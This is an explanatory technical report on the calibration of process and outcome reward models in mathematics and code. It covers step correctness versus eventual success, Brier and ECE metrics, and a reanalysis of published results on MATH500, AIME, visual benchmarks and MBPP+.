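# How Process and Outcome Reward Models Misjudge the Chance of Success on Hard and Easy Problems

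## What does it mean for a reward model to be overconfident?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a problem and an attempted solution and outputs a score for how good the attempt is. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers often train reward models on attempts marked right or wrong. The score then lies between 0 and 1 and is naturally read as a probability, so about eight in ten attempts that score 0.8 should succeed. A reward model is overconfident on a set of problems when its average score is higher than the measured success rate, and underconfident when its average score is lower.

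The usual summary of the evidence is that reward models are overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. For example, *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports scores well above measured success rates, with the largest gaps on hard competition problems. The summary is difficult to test because the same score can stand for two different quantities, and "hard" has at least three definitions in this literature.

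### One problem in three steps

GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released, contains a problem about cookies. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? A solution takes three steps:

1. 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
2. 12 × 8 = 96 cookies.
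3. 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each.

The language model that writes such solutions is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. It samples words with some randomness, so running it a hundred times on the problem about Beth's cookies gives a hundred solutions, some of them wrong. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer, 6, and assigns a pass/fail label of 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For code, the label depends on whether the code passes its tests.

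The label depends on the last line alone. Suppose a solution miscalculates 12 × 8 as 98, divides by 16, gets 6.125 and rounds to 6. It earns a 1. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge such false positives. The reference can be wrong too: in one of the three sample problems they print, about sodas at a party, the reference solution adds a stray 3 and arrives at 11 left over, where the right count is 14. A policy that counts correctly there earns a 0. (They estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors that break them.)

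An outcome reward model scores a finished solution. Cobbe and colleagues built one, which they called a verifier, by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, labeling each solution pass or fail, and training a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N (here, N = 100). A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after every step, so the three-step solution to the problem about Beth's cookies gets three scores. A search procedure can use these scores to drop a bad partial solution before the policy finishes it.

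### Why a score can be a probability

Training on nothing except ones and zeros can still produce a meaningful 0.7. The reason lies in the loss, the penalty that training drives down. The standard choice is cross-entropy: a score r costs −log r when the label is 1 and −log(1 − r) when the label is 0. Take a group of attempts that the reward model cannot tell apart, and let q be the share of them with label 1. If they all get the score r, the average loss is

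L(r) = −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r),

and its derivative is

L′(r) = (r − q) / (r(1 − r)).

The derivative is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above it, so the loss is lowest at r = q. When q = 0.25, no single label equals 0.25, but a score of 0.25 still gives the lowest average loss, 0.56, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 1.75 for a score of 0.9.

The same algebra applies when labels are fractions, such as "three of eight attempts succeeded", because cross-entropy is linear in the label. The loss is lowest when the model predicts the average fraction. Park and colleagues call this only approximately true for cross-entropy, but it is exact. Squared error is also lowest at the average fraction.

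This guarantee applies only to a reward model that has fully minimised its loss, on problems and solutions like those in training, and it makes the score the probability of whatever event the labels record. A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability, because developers can squeeze any reward into that range with a sigmoid function. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives a case where the squeezed score was 0.90 and the true rate was 0.47.

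### Correct so far, or correct in the end?

After the first of three steps, a process reward model has no final answer to check. Authors give two accounts of what it should predict at that point, and *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the literature often doesn't distinguish the terms clearly.

One answer is step correctness, meaning that every step so far is right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines this for a prefix, which is the problem plus the steps written up to some point. A prefix is erroneous once it contains an erroneous step, and it stays erroneous however the solution continues. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same target and looks only for the first wrong step, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake.

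The other answer is the chance of eventual success, meaning the chance that the policy will reach the right final answer if it continues from this point. In reinforcement learning, a model of this chance is called a value function. Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier was one, because its score after each token (a word or fragment of a word) predicted whether the finished solution would be correct.

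The cookie problem shows how much step correctness and the chance of eventual success can differ. Suppose the policy is weak and often makes mistakes in division. After "8 dozen cookies", step correctness is 1, but the chance of success might be 0.7. After "12 × 8 = 98", step correctness is 0 and stays there, but the chance of success might still be 0.4, because some continuations round 6.125 to 6 and others correct the error. (Both probabilities are invented.) Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found both mismatches when they built training data. Continuations sometimes reached right answers from wrong steps and wrong answers from right ones. They conclude that a process reward model should judge the current step, which is a different task from predicting whether the solution will eventually succeed.

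Suppose a solution to an olympiad problem opens with a correct but trivial step, and the policy then fails nine times in ten. A score of 0.95 would be a good assessment of the step but far too high as an estimate of the chance of success, which is 10%. Some of the overestimation that Park and colleagues found may come from this mismatch, because the main model whose scores they compared with success rates was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues built to assess whether steps are correct. Park and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that people do read these scores as chances of success, for instance to decide how many attempts a problem deserves, and that the mismatch is an error for that use. This seems right, but it means the finding is about one use of the score and leaves open how well the model assesses the correctness of steps.

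The difficulty mostly disappears once a solution is finished, because the answer either matches the reference or doesn't. An outcome reward model's score of 0.7 then reflects uncertainty about a fact that is already settled. Halfway through a solution, the outcome is still open, so the chance of success is itself between 0 and 1.

### Success probability belongs to a policy

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the definition with every ingredient on show. For a prefix c and a policy π,

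q(c, π) = Pr(final answer is correct | c, π).

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also allows an empty prefix, which gives the policy's chance of solving the problem before it has written anything. Some papers leave the policy π out of the notation. For example, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) conditions only on the problem and the steps, which is simpler but makes it easy to forget that a policy has to complete the solution.

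Because q can't be observed directly, researchers estimate it with rollouts. They sample N completions from the prefix, count the K that end correctly, and take K/N. Park and colleagues used 8 rollouts per prefix, and Qiao and colleagues used 16. The standard error of this estimate is √(q(1 − q)/N). At q = 0.5, it is about 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.125 with 16. A gap of 0.15 on one prefix may therefore be due to chance, but the same average gap over thousands of prefixes is much harder to attribute to chance.

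The dependence on the policy has an awkward consequence. A strong model and a weak one can stand at the same prefix with very different prospects, yet the reward model receives only the text, and so returns the same score for both. At most one of them can match it. Qiao and colleagues make the point with an identity. If π₁ is the policy whose rollouts supplied the training labels and π₂ the policy now in use, then

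r − q(c, π₂) = [r − q(c, π₁)] + [q(c, π₁) − q(c, π₂)].

The left side is the signed error, which is the score minus the success rate of the policy in use. It is positive when the reward model overestimates. The first bracket is the reward model's error about the policy it learned from, and the second is the difference between the two policies' success rates. Suppose the score is 0.85, the labelling policy succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the policy in use succeeds 35 percent of the time. The signed error is +0.50, with 0.05 from the reward model's own error and 0.45 from the difference between the policies. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) deliberately chooses which policy to measure against, using continuations from a "prover policy" separate from the policy in training to measure the progress a step makes.

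### Ten predictions

The table lists ten invented prefixes for comparing the measures of miscalibration. Five come from problems the policy usually fails and five from problems it usually solves.

| Prefix | Problem | Score r | Success rate q | Signed error e | e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hard | 0.25 | 0.1 | +0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 2 | hard | 0.45 | 0.1 | +0.35 | 0.1225 |
| 3 | hard | 0.45 | 0.2 | +0.25 | 0.0625 |
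| 4 | hard | 0.65 | 0.2 | +0.45 | 0.2025 |
| 5 | hard | 0.65 | 0.4 | +0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | easy | 0.55 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 7 | easy | 0.55 | 0.7 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 8 | easy | 0.75 | 0.9 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 9 | easy | 0.75 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | easy | 0.95 | 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.0025 |

This reward model's average signed error is +0.29 on the hard problems and −0.17 on the easy ones, which fits the usual summary that reward models are overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. The average over all the problems is only +0.06 because the errors partly cancel.

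The Brier score is the mean of the squared errors, here 0.0645. Squaring discards the sign, but the sign is easy to recover. An error cannot be positive and negative at once, so for every prediction

e² = max(e, 0)² + max(−e, 0)²,

and the Brier score splits exactly into an overestimation part and an underestimation part. In the table they are 0.04725 and 0.01725. Park and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues both use the overestimation part as a measure in its own right, the positive Brier score. Subtracting it from the full score gives the underestimation part, which is handy for anyone who wants to know about easy problems.

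However, splitting the error into overestimation and underestimation requires measured success rates, because single pass/fail outcomes give misleading results. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.7 meets a failure 30 percent of the time, with an error of +0.7, and a success 70 percent of the time, with an error of −0.3. Overestimation then contributes 0.147 to the mean squared error and underestimation contributes 0.063, so the score looks overconfident even though it is calibrated. The same arithmetic makes a calibrated score of 0.3 look underconfident. Success rates estimated from only eight rollouts have the same problem to a lesser degree.

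Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by score, takes the absolute gap between average score and average success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. For the same predictions in the table, ECE is 0.23 with ten bins of width 0.1 and 0.07 with five bins of width 0.2. ECE falls because the wider bins put prefixes 2 and 3 together with 6 and 7, and prefixes 4 and 5 together with 8 and 9, so overestimates on hard problems cancel underestimates on easy ones. Average calibration error, a variant that counts every non-empty bin equally, is 0.21 with the ten bins.

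In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) object that the choice of bins is arbitrary enough to let an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident. Their version of ECE weights bins by width, but the objection still applies. They also prove that when narrow bins contain few observations, even perfectly calibrated forecasts show a positive error. For example, the share of heads in ten fair coin flips differs from the forecast of 0.5 by 0.12 on average. Qiao and colleagues use 10 bins and Ma and colleagues use 12, over a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, so small differences between ECE figures from different papers mean little.

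### Calibrated, and useless

A worse problem with ECE is that a reward model can get a perfect result by ignoring its input. The average success rate in the table is 0.54. If the model gives every prefix a score of 0.54, all ten land in one bin, the average score equals the average success rate, and the ECE is zero. Park and colleagues warn of this. The Brier score does get worse, rising to 0.128, twice that of the original scores. The constant score is overconfident by 0.34 on the hard problems and underconfident by 0.34 on the easy ones, so a model with an ECE of zero can show this pattern more strongly than the original scores do.

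A reward model can rank solutions well without being calibrated. Halving every score in the table would not change the order of the prefixes, but it would lower the average signed error from +0.06 to −0.24. Best-of-N uses only the order of scores among solutions to the same problem, so it would select the same solutions if a reward model added 0.3 to every score on every hard problem. Good best-of-N results are therefore not evidence of calibration. The values of the scores matter when someone compares them across problems or against a threshold.

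### What counts as hard

Many comparisons use whole benchmarks. Park and colleagues compare MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, with 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The AIME problems are harder, but Park and colleagues also class them as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the reward model's training problems. If the error is larger on AIME, the cause could be difficulty, unfamiliarity or both.

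A benchmark's own difficulty grades avoid some of this. MATH sorts its problems into levels 1 to 5, so a researcher can compare easy and hard problems from one source. However, the grades are the same for every policy, and policies differ in ability. In Park and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B solved 23 percent of MATH500 on a single attempt and Qwen-2.5-7B solved 80 percent. A level 3 problem may be nearly impossible for the Llama model but easy for the Qwen model.

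The definition of difficulty closest to this report's subject is the policy's own success rate, which Park and colleagues use as a proxy for difficulty when deciding how many attempts to sample. This measure adapts to the policy, but it also appears in the signed error, which is the score minus the success rate. When problems are sorted by success rate, any imperfect score will therefore tend to look too high where the rate is lowest and too low where it is highest. The constant guess of 0.54 showed this pattern even though it used no information about individual problems.

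## How far do process reward scores depart from true success rates?

Comparing whole benchmarks avoids the circularity of sorting problems by success rate, because the measured rates don't determine which problems count as hard. Park and colleagues compared MATH500 and AIME using three process reward models and six policies. The scores overestimated the chance of success on both benchmarks, usually by much more on AIME. For the policy R1-Qwen-7B, the ECE was 0.11 on MATH500 and 0.51 on AIME. Their published figures can also be used to partly test the claim that reward models are underconfident on easy problems.

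### Eight solutions and eight rollouts

Most of their experiments use the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They chose it because it was the best small open model on PRMBench, which tests how well process reward models find errors in individual steps. They repeated the measurements with Math-Shepherd, which was trained on automatically generated labels, and with ReasonEval, which also checks whether a step is redundant.

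The policies are two Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and two "R1" models, which are Llama and Qwen models trained on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They range from about 1 billion to about 8 billion parameters.

Park and colleagues have a policy write eight solutions to each problem. They cut each solution after every step, then have the policy write eight new continuations from each resulting prefix to measure its success rate.

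Estimating true success rates by sampling continuations takes a lot of computing. Park and colleagues put a typical solution at 20 steps or more. With 8 solutions per problem and 8 continuations from the prefix ending at each step, one problem needs about 8 × 20 × 8 = 1,280 continuations from each policy. At that length, the 60 AIME problems supply about 9,600 prefixes per policy.

### Larger errors on AIME, with one exception

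Park and colleagues plot the signed errors as histograms. The histograms skew to the right, with few negative errors, whereas an unbiased reward model's errors would average zero. Some also have a noticeable peak near +1, where the reward model gives a score close to 1 to prefixes from which almost no continuation succeeds. The skew is stronger on AIME and for weaker policies.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before any correction. "Solved" is the share of single attempts that succeed. The underestimation share is calculated from their published Brier scores and is explained in the next part of this section.

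| Policy | MATH500: solved | ECE | Underestimation share | AIME: solved | ECE | Underestimation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 8% | 0.4% | 0.24 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 13% | 3% | 0.28 | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 15% | 9% | 0.40 | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 16% | 9% | 0.35 | 3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 29% | 8% | 0.48 | 3% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 29% | 14% | 0.51 | 3% |

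(The paper also lists average calibration error. For the uncorrected scores on MATH500, that column repeats the ECE column digit for digit, which looks like a copying mistake, so it is best ignored.)

ECE is higher on AIME for five of the six policies. The exception is Llama-3.2-1B, whose ECE falls from 0.28 to 0.24 and whose Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.19. AIME is harder for this policy than for any of the others, so this result conflicts with the usual summary that calibration is worse on harder problems.

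Adding ECE to the policy's solve rate gives a rough estimate of the average score on AIME. ECE equals the average signed error when scores are too high in every bin, which must be nearly true on AIME. The average success rate over prefixes should also be close to the solve rate, since the policy is continuing its own solutions. The estimate for Llama-3.2-1B is about 0.24. On MATH500, its average score can't have been much above 0.23 + 0.28 = 0.51. The average score may therefore have fallen by about as much as the solve rate between MATH500 and AIME, which would explain why the error stayed roughly the same size.

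For R1-Qwen-7B, the same calculation gives an average score of about 0.65 on AIME and at most 0.87 on MATH500. From MATH500 to AIME, the solve rate fell by more than 60 percentage points, while the score fell by perhaps 20, which is far too little. Overestimation therefore depends on how far the score falls as well as on how hard the problems are. If a policy rarely succeeds even on MATH500, its solve rate can't fall much further on harder problems.

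### How much of the error is underestimation?

Subtracting Park and colleagues' positive Brier scores from their full Brier scores leaves the squared error due to underestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B, this error is 0.1480 − 0.1056 = 0.0424 on MATH500, or 29 percent of the full score, and 0.4144 − 0.4018 = 0.0126 on AIME, or 3 percent.

Across the six policies, underestimation accounts for 8 to 29 percent of the squared error on MATH500 and 1 to 3 percent on AIME. The amount of underestimation is also two to ten times as large on MATH500, so its larger share is not simply a result of smaller overestimation. These differences are in the direction expected from the usual summary. But overestimation accounts for at least 70 percent of the squared error in every row, including the one for Qwen-2.5-7B, which solves 80 percent of MATH500.

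Noise from the rollouts accounts for some of the apparent underestimation, but with eight rollouts it can add at most about 0.031 on average to the underestimation part of the squared error. This limit is the largest possible variance of the measured rate, which is q(1 − q)/8 for a true rate of q and so never exceeds 1/32. If the score is at or above the true rate, any measured underestimation comes from lucky rollouts, and its expected square can't exceed the variance. If the score is below the true rate, noise adds exactly the variance to the expected squared error.

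The two R1 policies exceed that limit on MATH500, with underestimation parts of 0.047 and 0.042, so some of their underestimation must be real. The other four policies have values between 0.016 and 0.027, which noise alone could produce in principle. Noise probably contributes less than the limit, since the variance approaches its maximum only when success rates are near one half. Noise is very small when a policy almost never succeeds, as on AIME, so rollout noise may explain part of the growth in underestimation from AIME to MATH500.

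Brier scores can also mislead about whether a reward model is underconfident, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. Suppose a model underestimates the chance of success for nine prefixes from easy problems by 0.1 each and overestimates it for a tenth by 0.8. Overestimation accounts for 88 percent of the squared error, yet the average signed error is −0.01, which is very slight underconfidence. So even though overestimation dominates Park and colleagues' Brier scores, that doesn't prove the average error is positive. Their histograms are better evidence, and they lean toward overestimation on MATH500 too.

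MATH500 also represents easy problems poorly, because it includes all five difficulty levels. If a reward model were underconfident on level 1 and strongly overconfident on level 5, the pooled figures could look like those in the table. Park and colleagues break down some results by level. For example, their method for deciding how many solutions to sample draws about four times as many on level 5 as on level 1. But they don't report calibration error by level, which would be the most direct test of the claim about easy problems. They have released their questions, prefixes and estimated success rates, so someone could match the problems to their levels and compute it.

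### How much weight can 60 problems bear?

It is safer to treat the data as a sample of 60 problems than as thousands of separate prefixes, because prefixes from the same problem are not independent. If a reward model misjudges one AIME problem, it may misjudge most steps in all eight solutions.

Sixty problems are still enough to show the main contrast. If the average error on each problem lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation across problems can't be much more than 0.5, so the standard error of the mean over 60 problems is at most about 0.065. Sampling luck won't explain the 0.40 difference in ECE between MATH500 and AIME for R1-Qwen-7B, although it could easily explain the difference between 0.35 and 0.40 for the two Qwen policies on AIME. Rollout noise is an even weaker explanation for the overestimation on AIME, because it can add at most 0.031 to the positive Brier scores, which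 run from 0.19 to 0.40.

A larger set of AIME problems would narrow the error bars, but it would not separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. Calibration figures for each difficulty level of MATH would help separate the two.

### The same reward model, with larger errors

Ma and colleagues rescored the data Park and colleagues released, using the same reward model and six policies. The two papers share an author, Kristjan Greenewald, so this is not an independent replication. Before any correction, Ma and colleagues report ECE between 0.17 and 0.44 on MATH problems and between 0.56 and 0.77 on AIME. These values are higher than Park and colleagues' for every policy on both benchmarks. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, Ma and colleagues report 0.77, compared with 0.51 in Park and colleagues' paper.

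Part of the difference on MATH may come from the choice of problems. Ma and colleagues label these results MATH500, but the underlying calibration data use 500 problems from MATH's training set. The choice of problems can't explain the difference on AIME. Adding an ECE of 0.77 to a solve rate of 0.14 gives an average score of about 0.91, while Park and colleagues' figures imply about 0.65. The same model should produce the same score when given the same text in the same format. The cause is unclear, but the two teams may have formatted the solutions differently or taken the score from different places in the output.

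The two sets of figures agree on the direction of the error and on the contrast between the benchmarks. The contrast is more consistent in Ma and colleagues' figures, where Llama-3.2-1B is no longer an exception because its ECE rises from 0.44 on MATH to 0.57 on AIME. But their figures give less support to the claim about easy problems. Underestimation makes up only 2 to 4 percent of the squared error on MATH and less than half a percent on AIME. The two R1 policies on MATH showed the clearest sign of real underestimation in Park and colleagues' table, but in Ma and colleagues' scoring of very similar problems, their underestimation falls to 0.007 and 0.004, which noise could easily produce.

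Park and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd's results as similar to those of the Qwen reward model and say ReasonEval already seems fairly well calibrated. Ma and colleagues' figures support this description of ReasonEval only for stronger policies. On MATH, its ECE is 0.10 for Qwen-2.5-7B but 0.21 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.48 for Llama-3.2-1B. The underestimation share moves the other way, from 2 percent for Llama-3.2-1B to 15 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. This again fits the idea that underestimation grows as problems become easier for the policy, although all of these shares are small enough to be noise.

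### Problems with pictures

Qiao and colleagues measured this gap independently, using different reward models and a different kind of problem, in which each question comes with an image. Three of their benchmarks cover mathematics (MathVision, the vision-only part of MathVerse, and MathVista), and the fourth, MMStar, covers a wider range of visual questions. For each benchmark, they sampled 1,000 prefixes and ran 16 rollouts from each, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

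Park and colleagues' results rest mainly on a model built to assess steps, but a mismatch between step correctness and eventual success can't fully explain the overestimation. Qiao and colleagues trained their standard reward model directly on the share of rollouts that succeeded, and it still overestimates the chance of success.

The table shows this standard model's results with two policies. The underestimation shares are again calculated from the published Brier scores.

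| Benchmark | InternVL3-8B: accuracy | ECE | Underestimation share | Qwen3-VL-8B: accuracy | ECE | Underestimation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 30% | 0.32 | 5% | 20% | 0.28 | 15% |
| MathVerse, vision only | 45% | 0.29 | 6% | 51% | 0.22 | 4% |
| MathVista | 66% | 0.15 | 18% | 70% | 0.16 | 22% |
| MMStar | 66% | 0.27 | 2% | 57% | 0.24 | 5% |

On the three mathematics benchmarks, ECE falls as accuracy rises for both policies. ECE follows the same order across the benchmarks for BetaPRM and DreamPRM, two other reward models that Qiao and colleagues trained for comparison. These results, from a separate team using separate data, are good support for the usual summary's claim about hard problems.

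MMStar is an exception to this pattern. InternVL3-8B has 66 percent accuracy on both MMStar and MathVista, but the ECE is nearly twice as high on MMStar, and underestimation almost disappears. The errors must therefore depend on something besides the success rate. Familiarity is an obvious candidate, since MMStar is the least mathematical of the four benchmarks.

The evidence that underestimation occurs mainly on easy problems is mixed. With 16 rollouts, noise can add at most 1/64, or about 0.016, to the underestimation part. On MathVista, the easiest mathematics benchmark, this part is 0.030 for InternVL3-8B and 0.048 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the reward model does underestimate some prefixes there. But for Qwen3-VL-8B the underestimation part is also large on MathVision, at 0.038, even though this policy solves only 20 percent of the problems there. That is more than three times the figure for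 MathVerse, where the policy solves about half. If underestimation occurred mainly on easy problems, it should be smallest on MathVision.

Qiao and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar problems from that of a change of policy. They trained a reward model on a collection of visual problems that excluded Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions. The errors centred on zero for held-out problems from MathV360K, which was part of the training collection, but were substantially larger on Geometry3K. A change of policy can't explain the difference, because the success rates for both sets came from the same source as the training labels. When a weaker policy supplied the rollouts, the errors became positive on average even on familiar problems, and more so on MathVision.

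The MathV360K result shows that process reward models don't always overestimate success. When the problems are familiar and the policy matches, the average error can be close to zero. But that average could hide opposite errors on easy and hard problems, and the comparison with Geometry3K doesn't hold difficulty fixed. A reliability diagram, which plots measured success against predicted probability, would reveal these errors if drawn separately for each level of difficulty. Park et al., Ma et al. and Qiao et al. all report calibration by benchmark instead.

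The average error does change sign in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, which tests a judge that had no training on step labels. The judge was slightly underconfident on the full set of training problems but overconfident on the hard ones, where it gave an average probability of 28 percent and only 17 percent of the answers were correct. This matches the usual summary, but the judge was scoring answers whose correctness was already settled, and the full set included hard problems as well as easy ones.

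## What do outcome reward models show in mathematics and code?

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Rudransh Agnihotri and Manasvi Kapoor of FuturixAI tracked a judge's errors while a small policy trained on its scores. The judge scores finished answers, as an outcome reward model does. Its average error on the full set of training problems had the opposite sign from its average error on the hard ones.

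### Too low on the full set, too high on hard problems

The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that FuturixAI built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. It reads a problem and a finished answer, then uses an added output layer to give the probability that the answer is correct, without generating any text. Language models tend to favor an option because of its position in a list, so Agnihotri and Kapoor pose the question with "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and average the two probabilities.

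They then adjust the average, p, with a two-parameter correction called a Platt fit:

r = σ(a · logit(p) + b),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and σ, the sigmoid function, reverses it. To choose a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, they used 1,024 labeled answers to MATH problems from four other models. Only 36 percent of those answers were correct. The correction lowers practically every score, taking 0.5 to 0.36 and 0.9 to 0.85. It stayed fixed from then on.

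The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on 5,584 problems from levels 3 to 5 of MATH. At each of 100 training steps, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 25,600 answers in all. The judge's scores were the reward, while a program separately recorded whether each answer matched the reference. A second run of 50 steps used only the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts, including 823 that it had failed all eight times.

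| | Full set | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | −0.04 to −0.06 | +0.11 |
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.11 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.89 |

(AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures ranking and is 0.5 for guessing.)

On the hard problems, the ECE equals the average error (a mean score of 0.28 minus an accuracy of 0.17), so the scores must have been too high in nearly every bin. On the full set, the ECE is larger than the average error, so the scores must have been too high in some bins and too low in others. If the average error was −0.05, bins with scores that were too low contributed about 0.062 to the ECE, and bins with scores that were too high contributed about 0.012.

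Sampling luck probably doesn't explain the change of sign. The hard run used 1,600 groups of eight answers and the full run used 3,200. The average error on a group must lie between −1 and 1, so the standard errors are at most 0.025 and 0.018, and probably much smaller.

The full set is a poor stand-in for easy problems because it leaves out levels 1 and 2, and 31 percent of it is hard problems. If the judge also overestimated by 0.11 on those hard problems during the full run, its average error on the other 69 percent would have to be about −0.12 to bring the overall average to −0.05. This is a rough estimate because the two runs trained different policies. Agnihotri and Kapoor break down the full run by difficulty for ranking but not for signed error. They plan to release every answer and reward, which would allow a direct check.

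The underconfidence may also be partly due to the Platt fit. Without it, the scores would have been higher in both runs, and the error on the full set might have been close to zero or even positive. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence on hard problems to the Platt fit too, since they fitted it to answers of mixed difficulty and then applied it where 83 percent of answers were wrong.

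They compared their judge with a second one that used the same Qwen3.8-27B model, the same prompt, both option orders and its own Platt fit. The second judge differed only in taking its probability from the softmax, the model's ordinary distribution over the next word, instead of from the added output layer. When a policy trained on the softmax judge's scores over the full set, the judge scored answers 0.09 to 0.13 too low, with an ECE of 0.141. So underestimation on the full set is not specific to FuturixAI's output layer. No policy trained on the softmax judge's scores for the hard problems alone, so it is unknown whether its error would also change sign.

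Two other figures from the hard run are easy to misread. Agnihotri and Kapoor report an average reward of 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, but these rewards include credit for partial progress:

reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress,

where progress is the judge's estimate of how much of the solution comes before the first error. If 0.73 and 0.41 were probabilities, the overall average would be 0.17 × 0.73 + 0.83 × 0.41 = 0.46, well above the reported 0.28. Failed attempts had an average progress score of 0.51 in a separate test. Working backward from that gives probabilities of roughly 0.2 for wrong answers and 0.6 for correct ones.

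The study is limited because FuturixAI was testing its own product and each result comes from a single training run. The judge is also not a conventional outcome reward model, since FuturixAI trained its output layer for general decisions and used answers marked right or wrong only to set the two parameters of the Platt fit.

### Conventional verifiers in mathematics

A limited search turned up no calibration figures split by difficulty for verifiers trained in the way that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2021. The published tests mostly measure how well a verifier picks out correct answers:

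- *V-STaR* (2024) uses its verifier for best-of-N selection.
- *AutoPSV* (2024) measures how often a verifier selects a correct answer from samples by policies with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters.
- *Generative Verifiers* (2024) uses the probability of the word "Yes", in reply to a question about whether the answer is correct, to re-rank solutions.
- *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trains a verifier with cross-entropy on 16 answers per problem and uses its scores to weight a majority vote.

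A calibration test of such verifiers would need no new rollouts, only the scores and labels that a best-of-N experiment already produces.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) separates hard problems from easier ones, but it too measures how well a verifier selects answers. A verifier trained on easy and medium problems improved accuracy on hard problems by 3.3 percentage points over a majority vote. Adding hard problems to the training data raised the gain to 10.5 points. The first verifier was evidently worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on hard problems, but its scores could have been too high, too low or correct on average.

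*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) compares a verifier's ratings with accuracy. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave most answers the top rating of 10, largely regardless of whether they were correct. After training, its ratings spread out and followed accuracy much more closely. But the plots group answers by rating, so they don't show hard and easy problems separately.

Other studies count a verifier's accept and reject decisions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) divides problems into four groups by difficulty and finds that verifiers recognize a smaller share of correct answers on harder problems. Their ability to catch wrong answers shows no consistent trend with difficulty. Verifiers reject correct answers partly because they often work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems they get it wrong. Such a mistake appeared in 39.1 percent of the cases where a verifier rejected a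 correct answer to a hard problem.

A reward model can reject correct answers and still be overconfident on hard problems on average. Each rejection is an underestimate, but hard problems have few correct answers, so overestimates of wrong answers can outweigh these underestimates.

Verifiers also differ in whether they accept too many answers or too few. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. At those rates, AceMath-7B-RM would accept fewer answers than were correct on any set where more than about 5 percent were correct. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted solutions,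 and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. The rates also depend on the score required for acceptance, so a strict cutoff can make an overconfident model look cautious.

### Reading code without running it

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested their judge on 1,024 answers to MBPP+, a set of short programming problems with unusually thorough tests. Before the Platt fit, the judge scored 487 of the answers above 0.9, and 74 percent of those were right. On MATH, 128 of 1,024 answers scored above 0.9, and 87 percent of those were right. For these high-scoring answers, the judge therefore overestimated the chance of a correct answer by an average of at least 0.16 on code and 0.03 on MATH.

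High scores were least reliable on MBPP+, the subject where the policies did best. Their answers there were right 60 percent of the time, the highest rate of the five subjects tested, compared with 36 percent for MATH. Difficulty, measured by success rate, therefore can't explain the result.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't identify which unusual inputs will break the program. Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the program sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item. For the list 3, 1, 2 it correctly returns 2, but for 5, 5, 3 it returns 5 instead of 3. Running a test with repeated numbers exposes the mistake, whereas a reader has to think of that case and then trace the program.

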